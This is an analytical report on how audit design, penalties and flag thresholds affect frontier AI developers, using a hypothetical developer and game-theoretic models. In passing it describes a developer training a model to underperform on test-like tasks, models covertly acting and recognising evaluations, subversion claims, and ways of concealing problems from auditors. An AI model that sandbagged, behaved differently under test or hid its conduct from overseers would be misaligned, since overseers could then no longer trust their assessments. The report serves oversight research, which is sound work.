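# How the design of audits changes the behaviour of AI developers

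## What auditing an AI developer involves

In an audit of an AI developer, an outside party checks the developer's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard. This report concerns companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI systems at or close to the best current performance. Auditing is new to frontier AI but long established in other fields, where accountants examine company books, laboratories test consumer products and inspectors measure chimney emissions. According to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI systems for others. Those that test frontier models before release need the developer's agreement.

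In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish two auditing activities, verification and evaluation. Verification determines whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. A frontier AI audit, as they define it, includes both and gives the auditor deep, secure access to information that the company does not publish. Most current work is an audit only in the looser sense of an outside check against a stated standard, because most outside assessors see only public products and documents.

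An outside auditor can help partly because it may notice things the company missed, and partly because the company has a conflict of interest, because the same people who want to release a model soon must also decide whether it is too risky to release. But the developer knows that someone will check it, and usually knows roughly how. It can respond by making its systems safer, by making the record look safer, or by keeping what matters out of the auditor's sight. Which response serves the developer best depends a good deal on the audit's design.

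### One audit from start to finish

A hypothetical developer, Larkmoor, is about to release a new model. It has published a danger threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if it completes at least 20 of 100 simulated network break-ins without human help. Larkmoor says the new model stays below this threshold. This is a safety claim, a statement about a system's risks, its safeguards or the developer's own practices that the developer asks others to rely on.

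An auditor can test a claim if it is specific enough to be shown false. "Our model is safe" is too vague to test, and real claims fall somewhere between these extremes. Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has agreed to assess four claims about OpenAI's models, which thezvi quotes in full in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions. Another is that the models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally. Neither claim includes a number, so Apollo will have to decide what would count against it.

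An audit's findings also depend on how much access the developer gives. If Larkmoor provides only the public version of its model, which refuses requests to hack, a low score is weak evidence about what the model could do if someone removed the refusals. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reports that, for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), a setup guide, and answers to a questionnaire. Auditors also need enough time. According to NPR, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the model Astra and got four. The voluntary standard SecureBio reports under states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

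Larkmoor's auditor then runs the test of 100 break-ins, and the model completes 14, well under the threshold. The auditor also checks whether the results call for a flag. A flag is a signal, produced by a stated rule, that a system, report or developer may be in breach and needs a closer look. This auditor's rule is to raise one if the score reaches 20, or if in more than five runs the model gives up on a task it had almost finished. The model did this in seven runs, so the auditor raises a flag.

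The audit's result now depends on how the auditor counts those seven runs. If it counts them as failures, the score is 14 out of 100. If it excludes them, the score is 14 out of 93, or about 15%. If it counts them as successes because the model could plainly have finished, the score is 21 out of 100 and Larkmoor's claim is false. Real evaluators face the same problem. When METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, roughly the length of task that a model can manage, it found that the figure depended heavily on how it detected and treated the runs it had flagged.

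Follow-up is whatever a flag sets in motion: an investigation, a retest, a discarded result, a required fix, a penalty. Larkmoor's auditor asks for the training records and runs the seven tasks again with small changes. The model completes all seven. That makes 21, and the auditor upholds the flag. (A careful auditor would also rerun some of the other tasks, since second attempts at failures alone can only push the score up.)

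The auditor writes a report, and Larkmoor reads it before the public does and asks for cuts. The effect of such cuts varies. METR spent about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 on internal data from Anthropic, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, "We redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

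The last stage is the consequences, if there are any. Larkmoor might delay the release, add safeguards, quietly raise its threshold, or release the model anyway. There is some evidence from AI developers themselves that findings lead to repairs. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found problems that developers then addressed before release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to lead responsible-AI strategy at Meta, is less hopeful about testing alone. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The two positions are compatible, because developers in the government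 tests had agreed to take part and presumably wanted the bugs found, whereas Bogen is worried about findings that a developer would rather not act on.

### How often a flag is right

Larkmoor's flag was correct. To see how often such flags will be correct, suppose auditors check 1,000 safety claims like Larkmoor's, 100 of which are false. All the numbers are invented.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
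|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Compliant | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of audited cases that are violations, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity, written *s*, is the share of violations that the rule flags, here 80 in 100, so *s* = 0.8. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of compliant cases that the rule flags, here 90 in 900, so *f* = 0.1. Specificity is the share of compliant cases that the rule does not flag, which is 1 − *f*, or 0.9.

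Only 80 of the 170 flags, or 47%, are correct, even though these sound like the figures of a decent test. The other 90 fall on developers who did nothing wrong. With *b* for the base rate, the share of correct flags is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), which drops quickly as violations become rarer. At a base rate of 1%, about 7% of the same rule's flags are correct.

Follow-up is therefore important. The confirmation rate is the chance that follow-up upholds a flag, written *c1* where there was a violation and *c0* where there was none. If *c1* is 0.75 and *c0* is 0.1, auditors uphold 60 of the 80 correct flags and 9 of the 90 mistaken ones. A developer in violation then has a *s* × *c1* = 0.6 chance of having a finding upheld against it, and a compliant developer has a *f* × *c0* = 0.01 chance.

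The table does not show real rates. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists about fifteen assessments of frontier models between March 2023 and September 2026, three of them without the company's involvement. Fifteen cases whose true answers are mostly unknown are not enough to estimate a false-positive rate. The table also treats the 100 violations and the 80 catches as fixed, but developers can respond to the audit. A developer that knows the flag rule can try to land among the 20 violations the rule misses, so a sensitivity measured on unprepared developers will be too high for prepared ones. A developer can also stop violating, which lowers the base rate.

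### What the developer can do about it

Some months before the audit, Larkmoor knows that the break-in test is coming. It could respond by making a real improvement. It might remove dangerous material from the training data, or build safeguards that hold up against attempts to get round them. Either would make the model less dangerous on break-ins in general, including ones the auditor never thought of.

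Larkmoor can also game the audit, which means improving the audited record without improving safety. It could do this without lying in the report. It might train the model to fail on tasks that look like the auditor's 100 while leaving its skill at real intrusions unchanged. It might submit an earlier, weaker version of the model. Or it might redefine "without human help" so that a successful break-in no longer counts if a person typed a single hint.

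Larkmoor might instead refuse to share the raw chain of thought, keep its strongest internal model out of scope, redact an awkward paragraph, stop making the claim, or leave the audit scheme if participation is voluntary.

If the model completes 21 break-ins in spring and 12 in autumn, the better score could reflect real improvement, gaming or some of each. Withholding access, by contrast, leaves a gap in the audit, but readers will notice it only if the auditor is allowed to tell them. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, has kept that right in its agreement with OpenAI. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report which access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined.

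Withholding information does not prove that a developer has something to hide. McCandlish gave two reasons for Anthropic's redactions, commercial sensitivity and the danger of showing others how to go faster, and the second is itself a safety reason. But a developer with a bad secret could give the same reasons, so outsiders cannot rely on them to tell the two cases apart. Three former OpenAI safety researchers, whose statements thezvi discusses, argue that the terms of OpenAI's current agreements make it easy for the company to keep things hidden, but this does not show that it has done so.

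A developer gaming an audit is also different from a model changing its behaviour when it is tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that cut covert actions by the model o3 from 13% to 0.4% of tests, but warns that models' growing ability to recognise evaluations may have distorted the results. If Larkmoor's model gave up on seven tasks because it had recognised a test, the score would mislead the auditor even though no one at Larkmoor intended it. The behaviour becomes a matter of the developer's conduct once Larkmoor trains for it, or learns of it and lets the score stand. An audit designer can hope to use flags and penalties to influence only the developer's responses, not the model's.

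### Who audits frontier developers, and on what footing

As of December 2026, most auditing of AI developers in the United States rests on promises and contracts. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the accord's four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from both. The companies have no common auditor or single testing method, and are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves.

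OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside groups, and it announced them on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. "Embedded" means that the assessors work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord. They differ a good deal from one another:

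- Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess its four claims about subversion, and will publish two reports.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks from early December examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and the two intend a fuller assessment in early 2027.
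- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's work is hard to call an audit even in the loose sense, because its main reader is the party being examined and it has no stated standard. thezvi notes that none of the four is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The access is also narrower than the "employee-level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) make this criticism, and Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

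Anthropic first committed to embedded evaluators in an essay that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. Six days later, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner, with each side expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's and to verify, among other things, that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. METR's 11-week review was a separate project. The British and American government institutes also test models, and they too work under voluntary agreements, as *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* shows in OpenAI's case.

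The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would write much of this into US law. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* summarises the text. Larger frontier developers would need an independent compliance audit every year. The very largest would also have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill had not become law by late November and had OpenAI's support. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

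The same bill would block state laws on transparency, third-party auditing, independent verification and incident reporting. That could affect Illinois's SB 315 and two California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 text of SB 813 provided for state-designated private bodies to certify developers' models, and the 2025 text of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct.

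Audits have a firmer legal basis in the European Union. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act, these powers were to start in August 2026. According to NPR, the Act recommends that large developers get outside evaluations but does not require them to.

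## Working out what the developer gains from complying, cheating or hiding

A fine of 3% of turnover sounds large, but its effect depends on how likely the developer thinks it is to pay, and on what it would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose Larkmoor would gain 4 by releasing its model with a false safety claim, and would lose 10 if an auditor upheld a finding against it. (The unit might be tens of millions of dollars. Only the ratio matters.) An auditor checks with probability *p*, and for now a check always exposes a false claim and never condemns a true one. Larkmoor then expects 4 − 10*p* from the false claim and nothing extra from an honest one, so the false claim stops paying once *p* reaches 0.4. With *G* for the gain and *F* for the penalty, a violation does not pay when

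*pF* ≥ *G*.

The reasoning comes from a 1968 paper on crime by the economist Gary Becker. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes his "rational offender" as someone who weighs the gain from misconduct against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. Only *pF*, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, matters to such an offender, so an enforcer can lower one if it raises the other. If the penalty is 100 instead of 10, checking 4 developers in every 100 deters Larkmoor as well as checking 40 did. Becker's argument favours large penalties and few inspections because audits cost money and threatening a larger penalty costs little.

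### When the auditor is choosing too

The condition above treats *p* as fixed, but *p* depends on the auditor, which has its own costs and aims. Suppose each check costs the auditor 1 and it values a catch at 10. If Larkmoor is sure to comply, the auditor will save its money by not checking. If the auditor never checks, Larkmoor will cheat. If Larkmoor is sure to cheat, the auditor will want to check every time, and Larkmoor would then comply. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side would always gain by changing its choice.

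Game theorists call this an inspection game. In its only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), both sides randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. Larkmoor is indifferent between cheating and complying when 10*p* = 4, so the auditor checks with probability 0.4. The auditor is indifferent between checking and not checking when 10 times the probability of a violation equals the cost of 1, so Larkmoor cheats with probability 0.1. The 0.1 could also mean that one developer in ten cheats, without any developer choosing at random.

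If the penalty doubles to 20, Larkmoor is indifferent when 20*p* = 4, so the audit probability falls by half, to 0.2. The auditor's payoffs don't change, so the violation probability stays at 0.1. Out of 100 developers, 10 still cheat. The auditor now catches 2 of them instead of 4, which would look like a halving of cheating to anyone who read only the audit reports, but the number who get away with it rises from 6 to 8.

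This result is known as the paradox of penalties, and it comes from Tsebelis (1990), *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, which treats crime as a game between criminals and police. As Spengler (2012) summarises it, a higher penalty lowers the probability of inspection but leaves the probability of offending unchanged. Spengler also reports Tsebelis's view that Becker's conclusion holds only where the offender faces a decision problem and not an opponent. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that the gain from offending does not affect the probability of offending either. If Larkmoor stood to gain 8 instead of 4, the auditor would check with probability 0.8 and Larkmoor would still cheat one time in ten. Cheaper audits do reduce cheating, and at a cost of 0.5 per check the probability of a violation halves to 0.05.

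Agarwal and colleagues derive the same structure for a pair of AI models in training, one that solves problems and one that decides whether to audit the answers. With Larkmoor's numbers and no penalty for a false alarm, their formulas give a solver that behaves well with probability 0.9 and an auditor that checks with probability 0.4. They also show that the two models do not, in general, return to this equilibrium after a small departure, so the rates may drift or cycle. To address this, they add a controller that keeps adjusting both models' rewards as they learn. In experiments on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, it cut made-up answers in programming tasks by up to 52%. This is evidence about training AI models, and AI developers have no such controller above them.

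The paradox is a theorem, but it holds only under several conditions. The penalty must already exceed the gain. If *F* were 3, Larkmoor would cheat every time whatever the auditor did, and raising *F* to 10 would cut the chance of a violation from 100% to 10%. The auditor must also value a catch equally whatever the penalty is. If doubling the fine also doubled the credit the auditor earned for a catch, the catch value would be 20 and violations would fall to 5%. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, split the payoffs of Tsebelis's game into finer parts, rebuilt the game from empirical findings, and concluded that the severity of punishment may affect offending after all.

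Laboratory experiments, in which volunteers play both roles for small sums of money, support part of the prediction. Stiffer penalties led inspectors to inspect less, as the equilibrium predicts, but they also led to fewer offences, which the equilibrium does not predict. Volunteers learning over a series of rounds probably respond to the penalty itself before they work out how the inspector will respond to it. A large company with lawyers might come closer to the equilibrium, but this is a guess.

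### Committing to an audit rate in advance

Much of the problem goes away if the auditor can make a binding commitment. Suppose it commits, before Larkmoor decides what to do, to checking with probability 0.41. Cheating then has an expected value of 4 − 4.1 = −0.1, so Larkmoor complies. If the penalty doubles, the auditor can halve the announced rate and get the same compliance for half the money.

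Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a general version of this result. They consider an agency like the US Social Security Administration, which pays a benefit only to applicants with assets below about $2,000 and can verify only some of the claims. The agency commits to an audit probability for each kind of report, and the applicants then play whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency. Even so, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the agency worse off or lowers social welfare. The proof assumes that audits always reveal a false report and that penalties are at least as large as the payment at stake.

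Their model also shows why the announced rate should be 0.41 rather than 0.4. In one of their examples, an honest report brings an applicant 1, a false one brings 2, and the penalty is 4. At an audit rate of exactly 25%, the applicant is indifferent between the two. A cautious agency has to assume that indifferent applicants lie, so it should audit slightly more than 25% of such reports. No rate is exactly optimal, because a rate slightly closer to 25% would always deter lying with fewer audits.

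Even a committed auditor would like to skip checks once Larkmoor complies, because each one costs 1 and finds nothing. If developers suspect that it will skip them, they are back in the inspection game. Commitment also isn't always worth the money. With a penalty of 10, the committed auditor spends about 0.4 per developer on checks that catch no one, whereas in the inspection game the value of the catches just covered the spending. In return, it prevents the 0.1 violations per developer that would otherwise occur, so commitment is worthwhile only if a violation does more than 4 units of harm to the people the auditor is meant to protect (2 units with a penalty of 20). For dangerous AI systems the harm could easily be larger, but an auditor rewarded only for catches would not take it into account.

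A statute can supply the commitment to audit. The annual compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act bill would go ahead even in a year when nobody expected to find anything. OpenAI's present agreements with outside assessors provide a weaker commitment, and a developer planning its conduct for next year can't infer much from assessments that last a few weeks or months.

### Honest and dishonest ways to pass

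So far Larkmoor has had two options, and its only loss from complying has been the gain it gave up. In practice, a developer that falls short of a standard can usually reach it in several ways, some honest and some dishonest. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives a small example about a loan applicant, which carries over to audits quite well.

A lender scores applicants on income, a credential and self-reported assets. An applicant can raise its income or fake it, can earn the credential but not forge it, and can fake the asset report but not honestly improve it. It is one point short of approval, and any one of these four actions would supply the point. Approval is worth 1 to the applicant, rejection 0, and exposure as a faker −1. Exposure leaves it 2 worse off than approval, so the expected total cost of a fake is its direct cost plus twice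 the probability of detection.

| Route | Direct cost | Full price at 5% detection | Full price at 40% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the credential | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Raise income | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake income | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Fake the asset report | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

When the chance of detection is 5%, the applicant's lowest-cost option is to fake an asset report, at a cost of 0.3. When the chance is 40%, the fake costs 1.0 and the credential still costs 0.6, so the same applicant earns the credential instead, even though its character, its abilities and the scoring rule haven't changed.

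The deterrence condition still applies, but *G* is now what the applicant saves by faking instead of qualifying, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, rather than the whole value of approval. The loss from exposure is 2, so a detection rate of 20% is enough to remove the gain from faking the asset report. The lender raised the rate to 40%, twice what it needed. Above 20%, more auditing can only hurt honest applicants, a problem that belongs with the choice of a flag's threshold. An auditor can also deter cheating without auditing more, by making the honest route cheaper. If the credential cost 0.25, the applicant would earn it even at 5% detection.

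Auditing one route can move the cheating to another. If the lender checked asset reports often enough to catch half the fakes, but still caught only 5% of faked incomes, the applicant would fake its income at a price of 0.4. The lender would also need to catch at least 15% of faked incomes to make honesty the applicant's best option. Similarly, if an auditor becomes good at noticing when a developer has submitted a weaker version of its model, the developer may train the real one to fail on test-like tasks.

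All of this assumes that honest compliance is worthwhile for the developer. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that when qualifying costs more than approval is worth, deterrence leads the applicant to drop out rather than improve. A developer would be in the same position if it needed a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build at a tolerable price. Stricter auditing will not produce the safeguard, and may only lead the developer to drop the claim or leave the scheme.

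The numbers are invented, and the general results behind them are theorems that hold only under certain conditions. They assume that the lender announces its audit rates and sticks to them, that the applicant's costs rise in proportion to the amount of improvement or faking, and that the chance of detection depends on which feature the applicant fakes, not how much. If large fakes are easier to spot than small ones, an applicant may do better by faking several features slightly, and auditors who look for one large fake will miss this.

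According to one theorem in the paper, two groups with identical costs, facing the same scoring rule, can behave in opposite ways if they differ only in how likely exposure is and how much it would hurt them. So if one AI developer games an evaluation and another fixes its model, observers should be slow to conclude from this alone that the second is more honest. The second may have been watched more closely, or the two may have different costs.

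### Paying to hide

The applicant could choose only whether to fake, but developers can also choose how well to hide it. They can spend money on lawyers to narrow an audit's scope, on preparing staff for interviews, or on keeping awkward results out of the documents an auditor will ask for.

Suppose Larkmoor gains 10 from a false claim and can spend 4 on concealment to cut its chance of exposure from 0.4 to 0.1. If the penalty is 10, cheating openly is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and cheating with concealment is worth 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, so Larkmoor cheats openly. If the penalty is 20, the values are 2 and 4, so Larkmoor conceals its cheating and the auditor catches it a quarter as often. Larkmoor would comply only if the penalty were above 60.

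Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, analysed offenders who can spend to reduce their chance of punishment. He found that the highest possible fines are not necessarily best, because high fines lead offenders to spend on avoidance, which is wasteful for society. Das and colleagues find that higher penalties never hurt. The two results are compatible because in Das and colleagues' model an audit always exposes a false report, so there is nothing to gain by hiding one.

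Malik writes about fines, but more auditing can have the same effect. Erica Plambeck and Terry Taylor model this in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, with clothing factories and chemical releases in mind. In their model, a buyer chooses how hard to audit a supplier. The supplier chooses how much care to take, which makes its factory more likely to be safe, and how much effort to put into hiding problems from the audit. If the auditor finds the factory unsafe, the supplier loses the contract. More auditing gives the supplier more reason to take care, but also more reason to hide problems, and a supplier that can hide them well needs to take less care to keep the contract.

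The table below applies a numerical version of Plambeck and Taylor's model, with invented figures. The contract is worth 20 to the supplier if the factory is safe and 10 if it is unsafe, because accidents also cost the supplier money. The supplier spends 10*r*² on care to make the factory safe with probability *r*, and 2*h*² on hiding that works with probability *h*. Audit intensity is the chance that an audit exposes an unsafe factory when the supplier hides nothing. The table gives the supplier's most profitable choice at each intensity.

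| Audit intensity | Factory is safe | Hiding works | Supplier fails the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58% | 21% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 38% | 9% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 55% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 58% | 79% | 7% |

Increasing the intensity of audits improves safety up to about 0.55 and reduces it beyond that. A buyer that audits at 0.75 gets the same safety and the same failure rate as one that audits at 0.2, despite paying for nearly four times the intensity. The developer just conceals more at 0.75, and nobody could use the record of passes and fails to tell the two cases apart.

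More auditing reduces care exactly when what Plambeck and Taylor call the backfiring condition holds. If *C*(*h*) is the cost of hiding successfully with probability *h*, the condition is *C*′(*h*) > (1 − *h*)*C*″(*h*). Roughly, the cost of hiding a little better must not rise too steeply. With the squared costs in the example, the condition becomes *h* > ½, so auditing backfires once hiding succeeds more often than not. Plambeck and Taylor also give a simpler sufficient condition for other cost functions, that the supplier is likely to hide successfully. Their evidence that many real suppliers meet the backfiring condition is anecdotal, as they acknowledge.

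Under the backfiring condition, some familiar advice is reversed. Paying a supplier less makes it take more care, because a smaller contract gives it less reason to lie. A buyer that can make binding commitments should commit to auditing less than it would otherwise choose, whereas in the plain inspection game commitment was a way to keep auditing after audits had stopped finding anything.

Penalties can also backfire, and in one of their numerical examples this happens because of the inspection game. The supplier has to pay the buyer a penalty if its factory causes harm. This leaves the buyer with less to lose, so it cuts its auditing effort from 0.62 to 0.38, and the supplier's care falls from 0.36 to 0.28. The supplier makes a higher profit than it did without the penalty. There is very little hiding in this example, so the paradox of penalties can arise even when a designer has dealt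 with concealment.

Making concealment more expensive does work reliably in the model. If the cost of hiding in the table doubles, the share of safe factories at an intensity of 0.75 rises from 58% to 81%. The failure rate also rises, from 7% to 12%, because hiding now works only 18% of the time. A buyer that judged the reform by its failure rate would think it had made things worse. Newswise, reporting on an earlier version of the paper, lists the sort of concealment Taylor had in mind: software that produces two sets of reports, hidden pipes for waste water, and managers coaching workers before interviews. He suggested that buyers and campaign groups work together to raise the cost of hiding, for instance with telephone hotlines for employees.

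For an AI developer, the equivalents would include protection for staff who report problems, and access to raw records instead of the company's own summaries. It is unknown whether frontier developers are past the point where more auditing backfires. Redactions, short testing periods and limited access all make it easy for a company to hide problems, which is some reason to worry.

### What the models take for granted about an AI firm

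Every calculation above assumes that *G* is known. For an AI developer, *G* might be the value of releasing a model three months before a rival. Nobody outside the company knows that figure, and the company may not know it either. Errors in *G* matter because deterrence in these models is all or nothing. If an auditor believes Larkmoor's gain is 4 when it is really 6, and so checks with probability 0.41, it deters none of the cheating. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an auditor can learn what agents stand to gain by trying different audit rates and observing the results, but their guarantees are for long series of audits. Frontier AI has had too few assessments for those guarantees to apply, and the assessments differ a good deal in kind.

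The models also treat the firm as a single decision-maker. In a real company, the people who decide whether to cut a corner may hold shares that rise with an early launch, while a fine two years later falls on the company after they have left. In Spengler's game with a briber, an official and an inspector, a higher penalty on the briber reduces bribery but makes the official so much more likely to reciprocate that completed corruption increases. A higher penalty on the official reduces completed corruption. An AI company is a different setting, but the result suggests that a penalty's effect may depend on who in the organisation bears it.

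In these games, a violation is a fact that a check either finds or misses. Misreporting income or assets more or less fits that description. Whether a developer has breached a claim such as "Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions" is more open to dispute, so a developer accused of a breach has a good chance of arguing its way out. That lowers the penalty it expects at any given audit rate and gives it a reason to word its claims vaguely.

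Finally, the penalty has to be large enough. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, the condition *pF* ≥ *G* can never hold when the gain is larger than the penalty, however often the auditor looks. If the fine were the only penalty, a developer that gained more than the maximum fine by breaching the EU's rules would profit even if the Commission were certain to find the breach. Lost customers and delayed products also count towards *F*, and for some companies they may matter more than any fine, but these losses vary a great deal between firms. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that a single audit rate deters only the firms with the most to lose, so an audit regime that keeps a large, well-known developer honest may do little to deter a smaller one that is running out of money.

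## Setting the threshold for a flag

Most of the calculations so far assumed that a check exposes every false claim and never rejects a true one. Real audits make both kinds of mistake, and with the same evidence an auditor can make fewer of one kind only by making more of the other. Larkmoor's auditor flags a model that gives up on more than five tasks it had almost finished, but the threshold could be set elsewhere. Honest models sometimes give up too, because they run out of time or lose track of the task, and a model hiding its abilities may give up only a few times. A higher threshold would therefore flag fewer honest developers but miss more dishonest ones.

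The table compares four thresholds for an auditor who checks 1,000 safety claims, of which 10 are false (a base rate of 1%). All the figures are invented.

| Flag if the model gives up on | *s* | *f* | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 10 tasks | 0.45 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| more than 5 tasks | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| more than 3 tasks | 0.90 | 0.30 | 9 | 297 | 3% |
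| more than 1 task | 0.95 | 0.60 | 9.5 | 594 | 2% |

With the threshold at five, *s* and *f* are the same as in the earlier example, but violations are ten times rarer, so the auditor raises 8 correct flags and 99 mistaken ones. For half the flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%. Lowering the threshold from five to three makes the imbalance worse, because it catches one more violation but adds 198 mistaken flags.

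If a rule deterred every violation, every flag would be mistaken, so a low share of correct flags doesn't prove that a rule is bad. To judge a threshold, an auditor also needs to know how it affects developers' choices.

### Why catching more violators can deter less

Suppose that a flag brings the penalty by itself, before anyone has investigated. A published flag might drive customers away, for instance, or hold up a release while a rival gets ahead. As before, Larkmoor would gain 4 from a false claim and lose 10 from the penalty, and to keep things simple the auditor checks every claim. A false claim is then worth 4 − 10*s* to Larkmoor. An honest claim is worth −10*f*, because the auditor sometimes flags honest developers too. Larkmoor does at least as well by being honest if 10(*s* − *f*) is at least 4, or in general if

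(*s* − *f*)*F* ≥ *G*.

With the threshold at five, the left side is 7, which is more than 4, so Larkmoor complies. With the threshold at one, the left side is only 3.5. A false claim is then worth −5.5 to Larkmoor and an honest one −6, so it cheats. Lowering the threshold lets the auditor catch 95% of violators instead of 80%, but it deters fewer would-be violators.

This happens because a penalty deters only to the extent that a developer can avoid it by complying. Lowering the threshold from five to one raises a cheat's expected penalty by 1.5, from 8 to 9.5, but raises an honest developer's by 5, from 1 to 6. The highest threshold in the table deters better than the lowest, even though it misses more than half of all violations, because an honest developer's expected penalty is almost zero. At that threshold, complying reduces the expected penalty by 4.4, just enough to keep Larkmoor honest.

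The condition does not include the base rate, so an auditor who wants to deter violations should keep lowering the threshold as long as each step adds more to *s* than to *f*, however rare violations are. Among the four thresholds in the table, this means stopping at five, where 93% of flags are mistaken. An auditor who wanted most flags to be correct would need a threshold above ten.

A larger penalty can make up for a low threshold. With the threshold at one, a penalty of 11.5 would deter Larkmoor again. But an honest developer would then expect to lose 6.9 per audit, and would probably leave if auditing were voluntary. Follow-up that clears honest developers before any penalty is imposed would make a low threshold much less harmful.

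Better evidence helps more than any change of threshold, because it can raise *s* and lower *f* together. Some kinds of audit still need much improvement. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors with full research records were barely better than chance at telling sabotaged research from sound research. When flags are that close to random, *s* and *f* are nearly equal wherever the auditor puts the threshold. If the gap between them is 0.1, the penalty has to be ten times the gain.

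### Where the condition comes from, and when it fails

The condition comes from the economics of law. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) traces it to a 1986 paper by Ivan Png, who added both kinds of judicial error to Becker's model of crime. In that version, the fine divided by the gain must exceed 1/(1 − ε₁ − ε₂), where ε₁ is the chance that a court punishes an innocent person and ε₂ is the chance that it acquits a guilty one. Since *f* is ε₁ and *s* is 1 − ε₂, this is the same condition. Convicting one more of every hundred innocent people weakens deterrence as much as acquitting one more of every hundred guilty people. *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1989) combines legal error with the decision to sue.

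The theorem assumes someone who cares only about average gains and losses and is choosing between complying and violating. Both assumptions matter, and so does the kind of mistake the auditor makes. Rizzolli and Stanca report an objection by Lando, who argued in 2006 that wrongful convictions do not weaken deterrence when the court convicts one person for another's crime. A thief is as likely as an honest man to be mistaken for some other thief, so the risk does not make honesty less worthwhile. Suppose an auditor traces a cyberattack to Larkmoor's model when a different company's model carried it out. Larkmoor runs that risk whether or not its own safety claim is true, so the risk gives it little extra reason to make a false one. Mistaken flags weaken deterrence only when a developer could have escaped them, or made them redundant, by cheating.

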